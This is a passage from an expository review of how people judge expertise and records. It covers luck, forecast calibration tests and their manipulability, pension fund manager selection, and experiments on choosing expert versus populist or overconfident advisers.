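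*A normative theory of luck* compares the 2012 model with two earlier ones by James March, in which expected skill stops rising among the most successful but does not fall. In March's 1977 model, competition has already removed the less skilled, so the remaining differences in success are mostly luck. This model fits a good shortlist for a senior post fairly well. In his 1991 model, the people at the top are those who took the biggest risks and happened to win.

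It is uncertain how often the very top performers are less skilled in practice. Liu and Tsay compared the citations of academic papers with researchers' own ratings of their impact. The editorial *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* reports that they found the largest gap between success and merit among papers with moderately high success. Well-known or well-connected authors could get a mediocre paper noticed, but the most cited papers needed quality as well.

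An employer may be right to build on early results even when they may have been luck. Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026), in *Selecting the Best*, model an organisation that wants to promote the more able of two competitors but can measure their performance only roughly. In their model, the best selection process favours whoever did well early, even when chance matters far more than ability. Favouring the early leader prolongs the effect of early luck, which is unfair to the loser and distorts the record that the next employer sees.

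### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

The undeserved good records discussed so far came from luck. Someone who knows how a selector will judge a record can also produce an undeserved good one deliberately. Statisticians and economists have studied this for probability forecasts, such as a 70% chance of rain.

A common test is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a person turns out to be right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) shows that passing this test can mean little. If dry and wet days alternate, someone who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated in the long run. A forecaster who says 10% before every dry day and 90% before every wet one is badly calibrated but far more useful.

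To measure calibration over *t* days, let *n*(*p*) be the number of days with a forecast of *p*, and let ρ(*p*) be the fraction of those days on which it rained. The score is

$$C_t = \sum_p \big(\rho(p) - p\big)^2\,\frac{n(p)}{t}$$

and perfect calibration gives a score of zero. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can bring this score as close to zero as he likes, with a probability as close to 1 as he likes, whatever the weather does. He has to choose some of his forecasts at random, and he needs enough days.

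The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities by which nature chose the weather, he could state them, suitably rounded, and be well calibrated. He therefore has a good reply to any strategy of nature's that he knows in advance. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees that he has one randomised strategy that works against all of them, so he doesn't need to know which one nature is using.

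The economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to a very broad class of tests. His theorem, as Foster and Vohra present it, has these assumptions:

- The test looks only at the forecasts the person made and at what happened.
- It reaches a verdict after a finite number of periods.
- Whatever process produces the outcomes, a forecaster who states the true probabilities will pass with high probability.
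- The forecaster knows the test and may randomise.

Under these assumptions, an ignorant forecaster can pass with the same high probability, whatever happens. In a one-day test, for example, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain may be exactly right, so the test has to pass him whether it rains or not. Anyone can therefore pass by saying 50%. Safe answers also exist in longer tests, but they are harder to find. Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster can prepare for a mixture of possible tests.

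A selector can avoid being fooled by an ignorant forecaster by requiring more than daily forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that tests which an ignorant forecaster cannot pass exist, but they must use predictions that depend on data not yet available. The forecaster has to say today what he would predict next month under each possible course of events. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed such a test. It requires a complete theory at the start, and a true theory is certain to pass. Any method of producing theories at random will fail on all sequences of outcomes except a topologically small set.

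This protects less than it seems to, because a topologically small set can still be very probable. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that, for any finite list of processes that might be producing the data, an ignorant forecaster can randomise his forecasts so that he will probably pass, whichever process on the list is the real one.

Other ways around the problem relax the requirement that a test must pass a truthful forecaster whatever process produces the outcomes. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) lets the tester start with beliefs about which processes are likely, but the resulting test rejects some informed experts. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers only theories that someone could learn from data, such as standard statistical models. The expert has to name a date by which he will have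 learned enough to make a sharp prediction. Both conditions are reasonable in practice, since a tester usually has some idea of what could happen.

The theorems cover the worst case, in which a forecaster knows the test and works out how to beat it. Real forecasters often fail much easier tests. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Foster and Vohra quote, studied pundits who gave optimistic scenarios a probability of 65%, but only 15% of those scenarios came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a probability of 70%, and 12% came true. So poor calibration is good evidence against a forecaster, even though good calibration alone is only weak evidence of knowledge.

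### Making the expert bet

A selector could instead offer a contract that experts will accept and charlatans will refuse. This is impossible if expertise means only knowing the probabilities, because any contract that every expert would accept is also worth accepting for a charlatan, whatever he believes. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, show that separating them this way becomes partly possible if expertise is the ability to find things out.

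In an example based on theirs, a treatment succeeds in either three out of four patients or one out of four. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct rate three times in four. The selector pays an adviser $370 to name the less likely result for the next patient, and charges him $800 if that result occurs. A non-expert who thinks success and failure are equally likely expects to lose $30, because he will pay the penalty half the time. An expert who starts with the same view can spend $40 on the pilot study, which cuts the chance of a penalty to three in eight, so he expects to gain $30.

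A charlatan who is convinced that the treatment usually works will name failure and expect to gain $170, so he accepts the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to all experts can deter every charlatan, whatever he believes. Their contract deters only people who realise how little they know, and many bad advisers are sincere. It also assumes that advisers care only about their average gain, and that the selector can make the penalty as large as necessary, which few candidates for a senior post would agree to.

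### Comparing rival forecasters

A selector usually has more than one candidate, which helps a great deal. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes a test called cross-calibration. Suppose that in some months one forecaster gave a 40% chance of a rise in unemployment and the other gave 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if there are enough of them, at least one forecaster must fail. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, he is certain to pass in the long run, while the other will fail for all but a topologically small set of true processes, however he randomises his forecasts.

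Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, use a simpler comparison. They multiply the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and choose the forecaster with the larger product. If one forecaster knows the real probabilities, an ignorant rival is unlikely to win unless his forecasts were close to them in all but a limited number of periods, and that number doesn't depend on his strategy. An ignorant forecaster tested alone can find forecasts that are safe whatever happens, but not when he is compared with an informed rival.

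Comparing forecasters prevents this kind of gaming but still takes a lot of data. When unemployment rises, the 40% forecaster's advantage over the 30% forecaster is multiplied by 4/3, and when it does not, by 6/7. If 40% is the true probability, it will typically take about 130 months, or nearly eleven years, before the evidence favours him by 19 to 1. It takes less time when the forecasters disagree more.

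The method also assumes that at least one forecaster is informed. If none is, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test still produces a winner. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version of their own test. Two ignorant forecasters will seldom both pass it if they don't coordinate their answers, but some real experts will fail it. A selector can apply this by asking rival candidates to forecast the same events, ideally many events with early results. Past careers rarely allow such a comparison, because the candidates made different decisions in different companies.

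### How pension funds choose investment managers

Fund management is a nearly ideal setting for judging people by their records, because results arrive every month and a selector can compare each manager with a benchmark, such as an index of similar shares. Pension funds, endowments and foundations, known as plan sponsors, hire outside managers on this basis, usually with the help of consultants.

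Skill is still hard to detect. A manager's information ratio is the average return above the benchmark, divided by how much that excess return varies. A manager who beats the benchmark by 2 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has a ratio of 0.5. After *T* years, the usual statistic for deciding whether the average differs from zero is about

$$t = 0.5 \times \sqrt{T}$$

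For a manager whose true ratio is 0.5, the expected t-statistic reaches the conventional threshold of 1.96 when *T* = (1.96/0.5)², or about 15 years. At that point the manager has only a 50% chance of having passed the threshold, and an 80% chance would take 31 years. Sponsors decide much sooner, typically reviewing managers every three years, according to the investment writer Larry Swedroe. After three years, nearly one in five managers with no skill will have done at least as well as this manager does on average.

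*The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examined the choices of 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003. The sponsors hired managers who had recently earned large excess returns, but these disappeared after the hiring. In a 2006 draft of the study, which LeCompte summarises, managers of US shares earned excess returns of 12.0% before sponsors hired them and 0.7% afterwards.

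The sponsors did not gain by dismissing managers either. Managers they dismissed, for poor returns or other reasons, typically earned excess returns close to zero afterwards, and sometimes positive ones. Where Goyal and Wahal could match a dismissal with the hiring that followed, they found that the sponsor would have done equally well by keeping the old manager. The published version of the study reports no difference between dismissed managers and their replacements, although Swedroe lists it among studies in which the dismissed managers did better.

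Comparing returns before and after hiring doesn't show what else a sponsor could have chosen. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) therefore compares hired managers with others offering the same investment style in the same region and year. It covers 5,245 decisions by 1,336 US sponsors between 2002 and 2017, involving more than $1.1 trillion. A typical sponsor had dozens of managers to choose from, so each had about a 1% chance of being hired.

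Personal connections mattered about as much as past returns. Links between a manager's staff and people at the sponsor raised the manager's chance of winning by 18%, as did links with the sponsor's consultant. Strong links with the sponsor raised it by 69%. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised it by 29%. These are relative increases on a chance of about 1%, so an 18% increase adds less than a fifth of a percentage point.

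Goyal and colleagues found no sign that sponsors chose better among managers they knew than among strangers, as they would if connections helped them judge a manager's ability. Connected managers also didn't charge less or deliver steadier returns. Connections had their clearest effect on small managers and on a sponsor's first investment with a manager, where sponsors had the least other information. Goyal and colleagues couldn't measure private benefits to the people making the choice, such as a quicker search or less blame if things went wrong.

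Over the next three years, hired managers earned 0.93 percentage points less in total than the managers the sponsors could have chosen instead. Public pension plans accounted for the whole shortfall. Managers hired by the other sponsors did no better or worse than the alternatives, so those sponsors hadn't found managers with higher returns through their searches, questionnaires and final presentations. In an earlier version of the study (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2020), which covered $1.6 trillion, the chosen managers also did worse than the rest.

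### Why investing is a special case

The evidence from hiring fund managers does not show that selectors in other fields do equally badly with equally good records. Investment managers compete to buy the same underpriced shares, and their buying removes the bargain. Any return above the market average is matched by somebody else's return below it. A whole profession can therefore be skilled while its members' results differ mostly because of luck, as in March's 1977 model.

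A good manager's advantage can also disappear once investors recognise it. Busse, Goyal and Wahal, whose findings Institutional Investor summarised, studied 6,260 institutional portfolios between 1991 and 2004. The best portfolios of US shares continued to do well for up to a year, and the best bond portfolios for up to three. Sponsors then put large sums into the top performers, whose excess returns fell sharply the following year, probably because managers with much more money to invest run out of good opportunities. Some of the managers whom sponsors hired may therefore have been skilled when they earned their records, even though their new clients gained nothing from that skill.

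A surgeon's results don't get worse when other hospitals notice how good she is. In surgery, and in much of management, a selector who identifies real skill can therefore expect to benefit from it for longer than in fund management. But the 15-year calculation depends only on how large the skill is compared with the chance variation in yearly results, so it applies equally to a chief executive with the same ratio. A chief executive's results are also harder to measure and owe more to other people.

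## Experiments in which people choose between advisers in an unfamiliar field

Unlike a pension fund, which can look up a manager's past returns, someone who needs advice on an unfamiliar question often has only the advisers' answers to judge by. An easy way to choose is to trust the adviser whose answers are closest to one's own, which works for people who already know most of the answers. In several experiments, people who knew too few of the answers also chose this way and usually picked the worse adviser.

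### An expert against a populist

In *‘Identify the Expert’* (2023), Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues gave ten economics questions to 600 people who matched the population of England and Wales in age and sex. Each question had two possible answers. After answering, people saw what two computerised advisers recommended. One, the expert, was always right. The other, which the researchers call the Populist, recommended whatever most people in a pilot survey of 120 had answered, and was right on four of the ten questions.

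Participants knew all of this, including the size of the pilot survey's majority on each question, but not which adviser was which. They were shown no credentials, faces or arguments. At the end they saw all the answers side by side and chose one adviser to answer the ten questions for them. They earned £3.15 if they chose the expert and £1.05 if they chose the populist.

A baseline group of 200 people chose using only this information. Another 200 also learned how many questions they themselves had answered correctly. The remaining 200 saw a stranger's answers and score instead of their own, so that pride would not affect their choice.

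| What people saw before choosing | Chose the expert | Chose the adviser with more matching answers (ties excluded) |
|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Their own answers and score | 42% | 62.6% |
| A stranger's answers and score | 34% | 68% |

All three groups did worse than if they had tossed a coin. *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* lists the study among its forthcoming articles.

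### The inference that people missed

Anyone who knew their own score could usually identify the expert with certainty, without knowing any economics. The expert is always right, and so agrees with a person on exactly the questions that person got right. Someone with five right answers should therefore pick the adviser who agrees with them on exactly five questions.

The supplement by Alysandratos and colleagues lists both advisers' answers, which are the same on four questions and differ on six. Suppose a woman got five questions right: the four on which the advisers agree and one of the six on which they differ. She agrees with the expert on five questions and with the populist on nine, because the populist shares her four right answers on the undisputed questions and all five of her mistakes. If she instead got three of the undisputed questions and two of the disputed ones right, she agrees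 with the expert on five and with the populist on seven. In both cases the populist's answers are more like hers, but she should look for the adviser who agrees with her on five questions, the number she got right.

Someone who answers *T* questions correctly, *d* of them disputed, agrees with the expert on *T* questions and with the populist on *T* + 6 − 2*d*. The two numbers are equal only if *d* is 3, in which case the score does not help that person choose between the advisers.

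People in the baseline group had no score, but they knew that the populist gave popular answers. Anyone who considers themselves an ordinary member of the public should expect to agree often with such an adviser. On average, people in this group agreed with the populist on 6.9 questions and with the expert on 5.2.

Many people had more answers in common with the populist than with the expert, or saw a stranger who did. Of these people, 17% in the baseline group still chose the expert. Knowing their own score raised this to 39%, and among those who saw a stranger's answers and score, 33% chose the expert. The score helped, but most people still did not draw the conclusion it allowed.

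Knowing their own score also seems to have led some people to choose worse. The percentages that Alysandratos and colleagues report imply that, in the baseline group, 23 of the 24 people who had more answers in common with the expert chose the expert. Among those who knew their own score, only 23 of 34 such people did, although the score confirmed that this was the right choice. These numbers are small, but they suggest that learning their score made people trust agreement less in general, and that few of them learned to compare the score with the number of matching answers. Because the losses partly offset the gains, the overall improvement from 32.5% to 42% was only just statistically significant.

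Alysandratos and colleagues conclude that overconfidence partly explains why people failed to choose the expert. They also conclude that reluctance to admit one's own mistakes is not the main obstacle, since people who judged from a stranger's answers did no better than those who judged from their own. People who described themselves as poorly informed about economic policy were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose the expert.

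When the person whose answers were on display had got eight or more right, between 80% and 100% of participants found the expert. When that person had got fewer than six right, mostly between 10% and 50% did. Someone with eight right answers must have got at least four of the disputed questions right, so they cannot agree with the populist more often than with the expert. The expert was therefore easiest to find for the people who least needed an expert's help.

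### Why careful reasoning was not enough

Alysandratos and colleagues also calculated which adviser a perfectly rational person would have chosen, given each participant's answers and confidence in them. In the baseline group, such a person would have chosen the expert in only 57 of the 200 cases, fewer than the 65 in which participants actually did.

To see why, take a question on which the advisers disagree, so that exactly one of them agrees with the participant. Let μ be the participant's confidence in their own answer, and let π be the share of the public that gives the popular answer. If the adviser who agrees is the expert, the participant must be right and the populist must have a different answer, which has a probability of μ(1 − π). If the adviser who agrees is the populist, the participant must be wrong and share the popular answer, which has a probability of π(1 − μ). The odds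 that the agreeing adviser is the expert therefore change by a factor of

$$\frac{\mu\,(1-\pi)}{\pi\,(1-\mu)}$$

This is greater than 1 whenever μ is greater than π. A rational person should count agreement in an adviser's favour only if their confidence in their own answer is greater than the share of people who give the popular answer.

One question concerned a country that introduces a 24% sales tax on fruit. A kilo of apples cost 100 pounds before the tax, and participants had to say what it would cost once the market had adjusted. Most people said 124. The economists' answer was between 100 and 124, because buyers want fewer apples at the higher price and sellers bear some of the tax. About four in five people in the baseline group got this wrong, but average confidence was above 80%. If someone is 85% confident and the popular answer has 80% support, the factor is 0.17/0.12, or about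 1.4 in favour of the adviser who agrees with them. If the same person knew that people like them are right only 20% of the time on this question, the factor would be 0.04/0.64, or 16 to 1 in favour of the other adviser.

The ideal reasoner multiplies these factors over the six disputed questions, so misplaced confidence produces the wrong choice even when the reasoning is faultless. Misplaced confidence was common, as 46% of all participants were more confident, on average, in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

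Given a score, the ideal reasoner would have chosen the expert every time, excluding ties. Participants chose the expert in 46% of these cases when they knew their own score and in 38% when they knew a stranger's. Misplaced confidence cannot explain these mistakes, because the score identifies the expert regardless of how confident anyone feels.

### When agreement is a good guide

The populist was especially hard for the expert to beat because Alysandratos and colleagues built it to echo the majority, on a set of questions where the majority was wrong six times out of ten. People in the baseline group got only about 36% of the disputed questions right. If they had got most of them right, choosing the adviser they agreed with would usually have led them to the expert. The experiment therefore shows how badly people choose in a field full of popular mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often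 the public takes charlatans for experts in general.

The answers scored as right are also open to doubt. Alysandratos and colleagues counted an answer as right if at least 70% of the economists they surveyed had chosen it. They had replies from 31 or 35 economists per question, about 11% of those they had written to. One question asked what would happen to the share of electricity from renewable sources after a government guaranteed wind and solar farms a high price for ten years. The expert answered that the share would be higher after five years, and the populist that this could not be determined. Someone who understands economics might still prefer the populist's answer out of caution.

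A human adviser can copy the populist's method by finding out what people believe and repeating it. For example, a candidate for a senior post can learn beforehand what the directors think of the company's problems and repeat it in the interview. This will work best where the directors share a mistaken view.

### Learning from the advisers' mistakes

People might choose better once they see an adviser get things wrong. *The Expert and the Charlatan* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that tested this with 272 students at two English universities. In most sessions, the expert had an 85% chance of answering each of the eleven questions correctly, while the rival, which gave the popular answers, got six right.

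At first the students saw only the advisers' answers. Of the 69 who did not know how the rival picked its answers, 15% chose the expert, compared with about 28% of the 203 who did know, though the difference may be due to chance. Among those who knew, students who chose the rival put the probability that they were right at 66% on average, compared with 60% for students who chose the expert.

The students then went through the questions again. After each one they learned the right answer and could switch advisers. By the end, 46% of the first group and 52% of the second had chosen the expert. Rational students would have done so in 70% to 75% of cases. The figure is below 100% because the expert's mistakes were random, and in some sessions the rival did as well or better. When Alysandratos and colleagues left those sessions out, one of their two models of rational choice predicted that everyone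 would have the expert for the last two questions, but fewer than 60% did.

People in this experiment quickly got a clear record of how two advisers answered the same questions, which selectors seldom have, yet many still stayed with their first choice. In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, a study of online financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues also found that people tended to stay with the adviser they had chosen, and that some relied on signals that had nothing to do with the quality of the advice.

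Sticking to one's own opinion does the most harm when that opinion is poor. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked tournament chess players to evaluate positions from past games and let them revise their evaluations after seeing another player's. The advice did not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger players, although good advice could have. One reason was that the weaker players lost more by keeping their first evaluation when the advice was better.

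### The flawed evaluator

People who judge expertise usually have flawed expertise themselves. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, calls this the "flawed evaluator" problem and argues that it makes people bad at recognising both their own incompetence and other people's brilliance.

A simple model shows what happens when a judge credits only the answers that match his own. The sheet he marks has *n* answers, of which *s* are right, and the judge himself is right with probability *p* on each question. When he and the sheet's author are both wrong, they have made the same mistake with probability *q*. The judge will on average give the sheet a mark of

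$$s\,p + (n-s)(1-p)\,q$$

Suppose a judge marks a 20-question test against their own answers, 65% of which are right. Each question has five options, so when the judge and a candidate are both wrong, they pick the same option about one time in four. A perfect sheet gets a mark of 13, about what the judges in Dunning's logic test gave. A sheet with four right answers gets 4.0, which is exactly correct, because the right answers the judge marks wrong are offset by the wrong answers the judge marks right. The same judge can therefore be accurate about poor work and badly wrong about the best. The marks also understate the gap between good candidates, since sheets with 20 and 16 right answers get 13 and 10.75.

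This judge still ranks the sheets correctly on average, but this can change when mistakes are widely shared. With only two options, two people who are both wrong always agree, so *q* is 1, and a judge who is right less than half the time will on average give better sheets lower marks. In *‘Identify the Expert’*, for example, a typical person in the baseline group who marked by matching answers would have given the expert 2.2 out of 6 on the disputed questions and the populist 3.8. The ranking reverses whenever *p* is less than *q*/(1 + *q*). A selector who knows little but makes unusual mistakes can therefore rank people better than one who knows somewhat more but shares the common mistakes.

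Dunning warns that organisations also go wrong when they rely on the wisdom of crowds and too few people can identify the best idea. If nine people vote independently, each with the baseline group's 32.5% chance of picking the expert, a majority will pick the expert only 13% of the time.

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested how well people judge others' performance. Students at Cornell University took a grammar test. Some weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back to mark five other students' tests, chosen to cover the range of performance. The correlation between the marks each student gave and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the top scorers and 0.37 for the bottom scorers.

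If correlations of this size held over a large pool of tests, the formula from the first section would give the top scorers about a 73% chance of putting two tests in the right order, and the bottom scorers about 62%. The bottom scorers were poor judges but still did better than chance, perhaps because grammar has fewer popular mistakes than economics. They also did not rate their own ability lower after seeing other people's better work. With only 36 markers and one subject, the study is weak evidence of how large the difference would be elsewhere.

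Dunning and the psychologist Jeremy Cone call the failure to recognise superior knowledge the Cassandra quandary, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. They argue that many people can recognise the wrong answers that reveal obvious incompetence, but when only the best person knows the right answer, it looks like a mistake to everyone else.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect and its critics

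*Unskilled and Unaware of It* is better known for finding that poor performers greatly overrate themselves, a tendency called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Students in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at about the 12th percentile on average, but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that this happens because people need the same knowledge to do a task well and to tell whether they have done it well.

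Critics replied that much of Kruger and Dunning's pattern would appear even if poor performers had no special difficulty judging themselves. Suppose nobody has any idea how well they did, and people at every level guess, on average, that they are at the 60th percentile, since most people think they are a little better than average. The bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, would then overrate themselves by 47.5 points, and the top quarter, whose average is 87.5, would underrate themselves by 27.5. The resulting graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's.

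Chance in test scores adds to this. Some people land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and their self-assessments look inflated beside a score that understates their ability. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made both points in 2002. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared self-assessed and measured intelligence in 929 people, using methods that avoid sorting them into quarters. They found little sign that less intelligent people were worse at judging themselves. In 2008, Dunning and his colleagues had corrected for measurement error in the test and found that the effect shrank but did not disappear.

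This criticism mostly does not affect the findings about judging other people. The researchers know how many answers on a sheet are right, so a judge's bad luck on his own test cannot make him undervalue a perfect sheet. In the grammar study, bad luck would have put some good students among the bottom scorers, which would have made the two groups of markers look more alike than they were.

A different statistical objection does apply to the perfect sheets. Nobody can give a perfect sheet too high a mark, so any marking error lowers its average. Judges who guess towards the middle of the scale when unsure would undervalue it even if they never compared it with their own answers. But they would also overvalue the worst sheets, and Dunning reported that people could recognise those. *‘Identify the Expert’* provides separate evidence that people compare advisers' answers with their own, because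 their choice of adviser depended on how many answers matched.

### Advisers who share one's politics or values

In the experiments so far, people relied on agreement about the subject they needed advice on. Joseph Marks, Eloise Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic Spillovers*, tested whether agreement about politics affects whom people consult on an unrelated subject. Participants had many opportunities to learn other people's political opinions and to see how well those people sorted geometric shapes into categories. They then chose whom to consult when sorting shapes themselves, and earned money for correct answers.

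Participants wrongly concluded that people who shared their politics were better at sorting shapes, and preferred to hear from them. They were also more influenced by them, even when they had good reason not to be. Someone confident in an economic opinion has some reason to think better of an economist who shares it, as the calculation with μ and π shows. The participants' trust is harder to defend, because political opinions are no evidence of skill with shapes and the participants had seen direct evidence of that skill.

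In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed Americans fictional scientists with excellent credentials and asked whether each was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. Participants read a short excerpt from the scientist's supposed book, randomly chosen to take one side or the other on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. People who valued hierarchy and individualism were much more willing to accept a climate scientist as an expert when the excerpt played down the danger, and the reverse was true of people with egalitarian and communal values. The credentials were the same in both cases, so the scientist's conclusion must have made the difference.

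Kahan and colleagues' result means that people with different values can look at the same degrees and posts and disagree about who the experts are. It does not prove that people chose the answer they wanted to be true. Someone who sincerely believes that the evidence on climate change is weak will think less of a scientist who calls it strong, just as an honest but overconfident participant thinks less of an economist who contradicts them. Naming an expert may still have some effect across political lines. *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter* (Dolan, 2025) reports an American study in which people, especially conservatives, judged scientific claims modestly more accurate when they came from a specific expert.

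There is also evidence that people choose advisers sensibly in everyday life. Marino-Fages (2026), in *Do People Know Who Knows?*, compared the people respondents ask for advice with those they spend time with. Respondents named financially and economically literate people more often for advice than for company, and the difference was largest among respondents who were less literate themselves. If people trusted those who shared their mistakes, the less literate should have been the least likely to seek out someone who knew more. Respondents may have had better evidence than the participants in the experiments, since they could see over the years how a friend's decisions about money turned out.

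## Experiments on confidence, credentials and argument as signs of competence

People can judge a stranger in an interview or a witness box, unlike a friend, only by manner, qualifications and argument. Experimenters have varied each of these while keeping the advice equally good, so any preference must come from the cue they varied.

### Preferring the surer adviser

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price et al., 2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser and also thought that adviser more knowledgeable. An early account of the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial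 advisors* (2001), reports that two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident adviser, although both advisers had been right about the same number of stocks.

Price et al. call this the confidence heuristic: people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. They also found signs that the preference for confident advisers was stronger among people who enjoy thinking hard, so laziness is probably not the whole explanation.

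Overconfidence can make an adviser's probabilities less accurate than always saying 50%. Suppose two advisers each pick the right direction for 16 of 24 stocks, but one always claims to be 67% sure and the other 95%. A standard penalty for a probability forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if not. The moderate adviser's penalty averages 0.22 and the extreme adviser's averages 0.30, while someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would get 0.25. Either adviser can help a client who only wants to know which way a stock will move, but a client who stakes more money on surer predictions will lose by relying on the extreme adviser's probabilities.

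### Why one mistake can reverse the choice

An adviser's confidence helps a novice if it rises and falls with the adviser's chance of being right. Suppose half of the advisers who claim to be 95% sure are right 95% of the time. The other half are bluffers, who always say 95% and are right 60% of the time. An unknown adviser who claims to be 95% sure then has a 77.5% chance of being right, which is still higher than the chance for a cautious adviser who says 70% and is right 70% of the time.

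Now suppose the novice sees each adviser make one mistake. A bluffer is eight times as likely to be wrong as a calibrated adviser who says he is 95% sure, so the confident adviser is probably a bluffer, and his next claim has only a 64% chance of being right. The cautious adviser's next claim still has a 70% chance, because he had said he would be wrong three times in ten.

If no mistakes come to light, the better choice of adviser depends on how common bluffers are. Once they make up more than about 71% of the people who claim to be 95% sure, the cautious adviser is the better choice from the start. A novice who never learns how the claims turned out cannot tell whether the share of bluffers is that high. Bluffing also carries no penalty in these conditions, so bluffers are likely to become more common. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe an arms race of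 this kind among politicians, each of whom has a reason to seem surer than the others.

People do reverse their choice when they see mistakes. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged confident witnesses more than unconfident ones. In one experiment, summarised by the British Psychological Society, two witnesses described a car accident, and participants at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants believed the unconfident one more. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people presume an informant is well calibrated until they get evidence about the informant's calibration. Children may not make this correction. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredited badly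 calibrated informants but five- and six-year-olds did not.

### When checking costs something

The participants in the witness experiments learned of the errors without having to look for them. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and could revise each guess after hearing from an adviser. They were told the adviser had seen the whole body. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and cautious ones 30%. Some advisers named the correct ten-pound range for all five photographs, while others were wrong every time.

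Sah and colleagues measured an adviser's influence by how far participants moved from their first guess towards the advice. A value of 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it. These are the averages for 377 people, mostly students:

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of cautious advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free after each photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
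| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, the difference in influence between confident and cautious advisers may be due to chance. Accuracy mattered much more. Accurate advisers had an influence of 0.82, and inaccurate ones 0.53. Participants gave their lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. Without feedback, they could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and they followed the confident ones almost completely.

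When feedback was for sale, 53% of the people with a cautious adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Declining was often sensible, because the price was one lottery ticket, half the most a participant could earn on a photograph, but the price was the same for both kinds of adviser. Among people who never paid, confident advisers had about twice the influence of cautious ones (0.83 against 0.42), while among those who did pay, confidence made no difference. People were therefore less likely to check on confident advisers, who had more influence when unchecked.

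### Confidence without a claim

An adviser who says "I am 95% sure" is easier to prove wrong than one who conveys confidence by leaning back and speaking in a firm voice. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared spoken claims of confidence with confident manner in 444 people recruited online, who had to pick a partner for a paid test of reading emotions from faces. Some participants read what the candidates had said about a practice round. The confident candidate said he had beaten the vast majority of people, and the cautious one thought he had probably scored below average. Other participants watched short videos in which the candidates talked about their backgrounds. One spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke confidently, and the other hunched forward and spoke softly.

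About 68% chose the confident candidate in both versions. They then learned that both candidates had scored below average and chose again. This time, 60% of those who had read the statements chose the cautious candidate, while 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one. The results were much the same in a repetition with 201 people, who learned that both candidates had scored 2 out of 10 when the average was 6.

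Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. The man in the video had never said that he did well, so his low score did not prove him wrong. When the candidate's manner clearly referred to his performance, in a later experiment, people held it against him too. It was reasonable not to punish the man in the video for a boast he hadn't made, but his posture was no reason to prefer him once both scores were known. Job candidates often show this kind of confidence, and an interviewer can test it only by getting them to make a definite prediction.

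Confidence can also raise people's status in groups that know them well. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, found that people who overrated their ability gained more status with their colleagues. In one of their studies, business students marked the names and events they recognised on a list that included invented ones. Those who claimed to recognise more of the invented items tended to have higher status in their groups. Sociable people may both overclaim and make friends easily, so this correlation alone does not show that overconfidence caused the higher status. Tenney and colleagues describe three studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore in which overconfident people kept their status after others saw objective evidence of their performance.

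### When confidence does track knowledge

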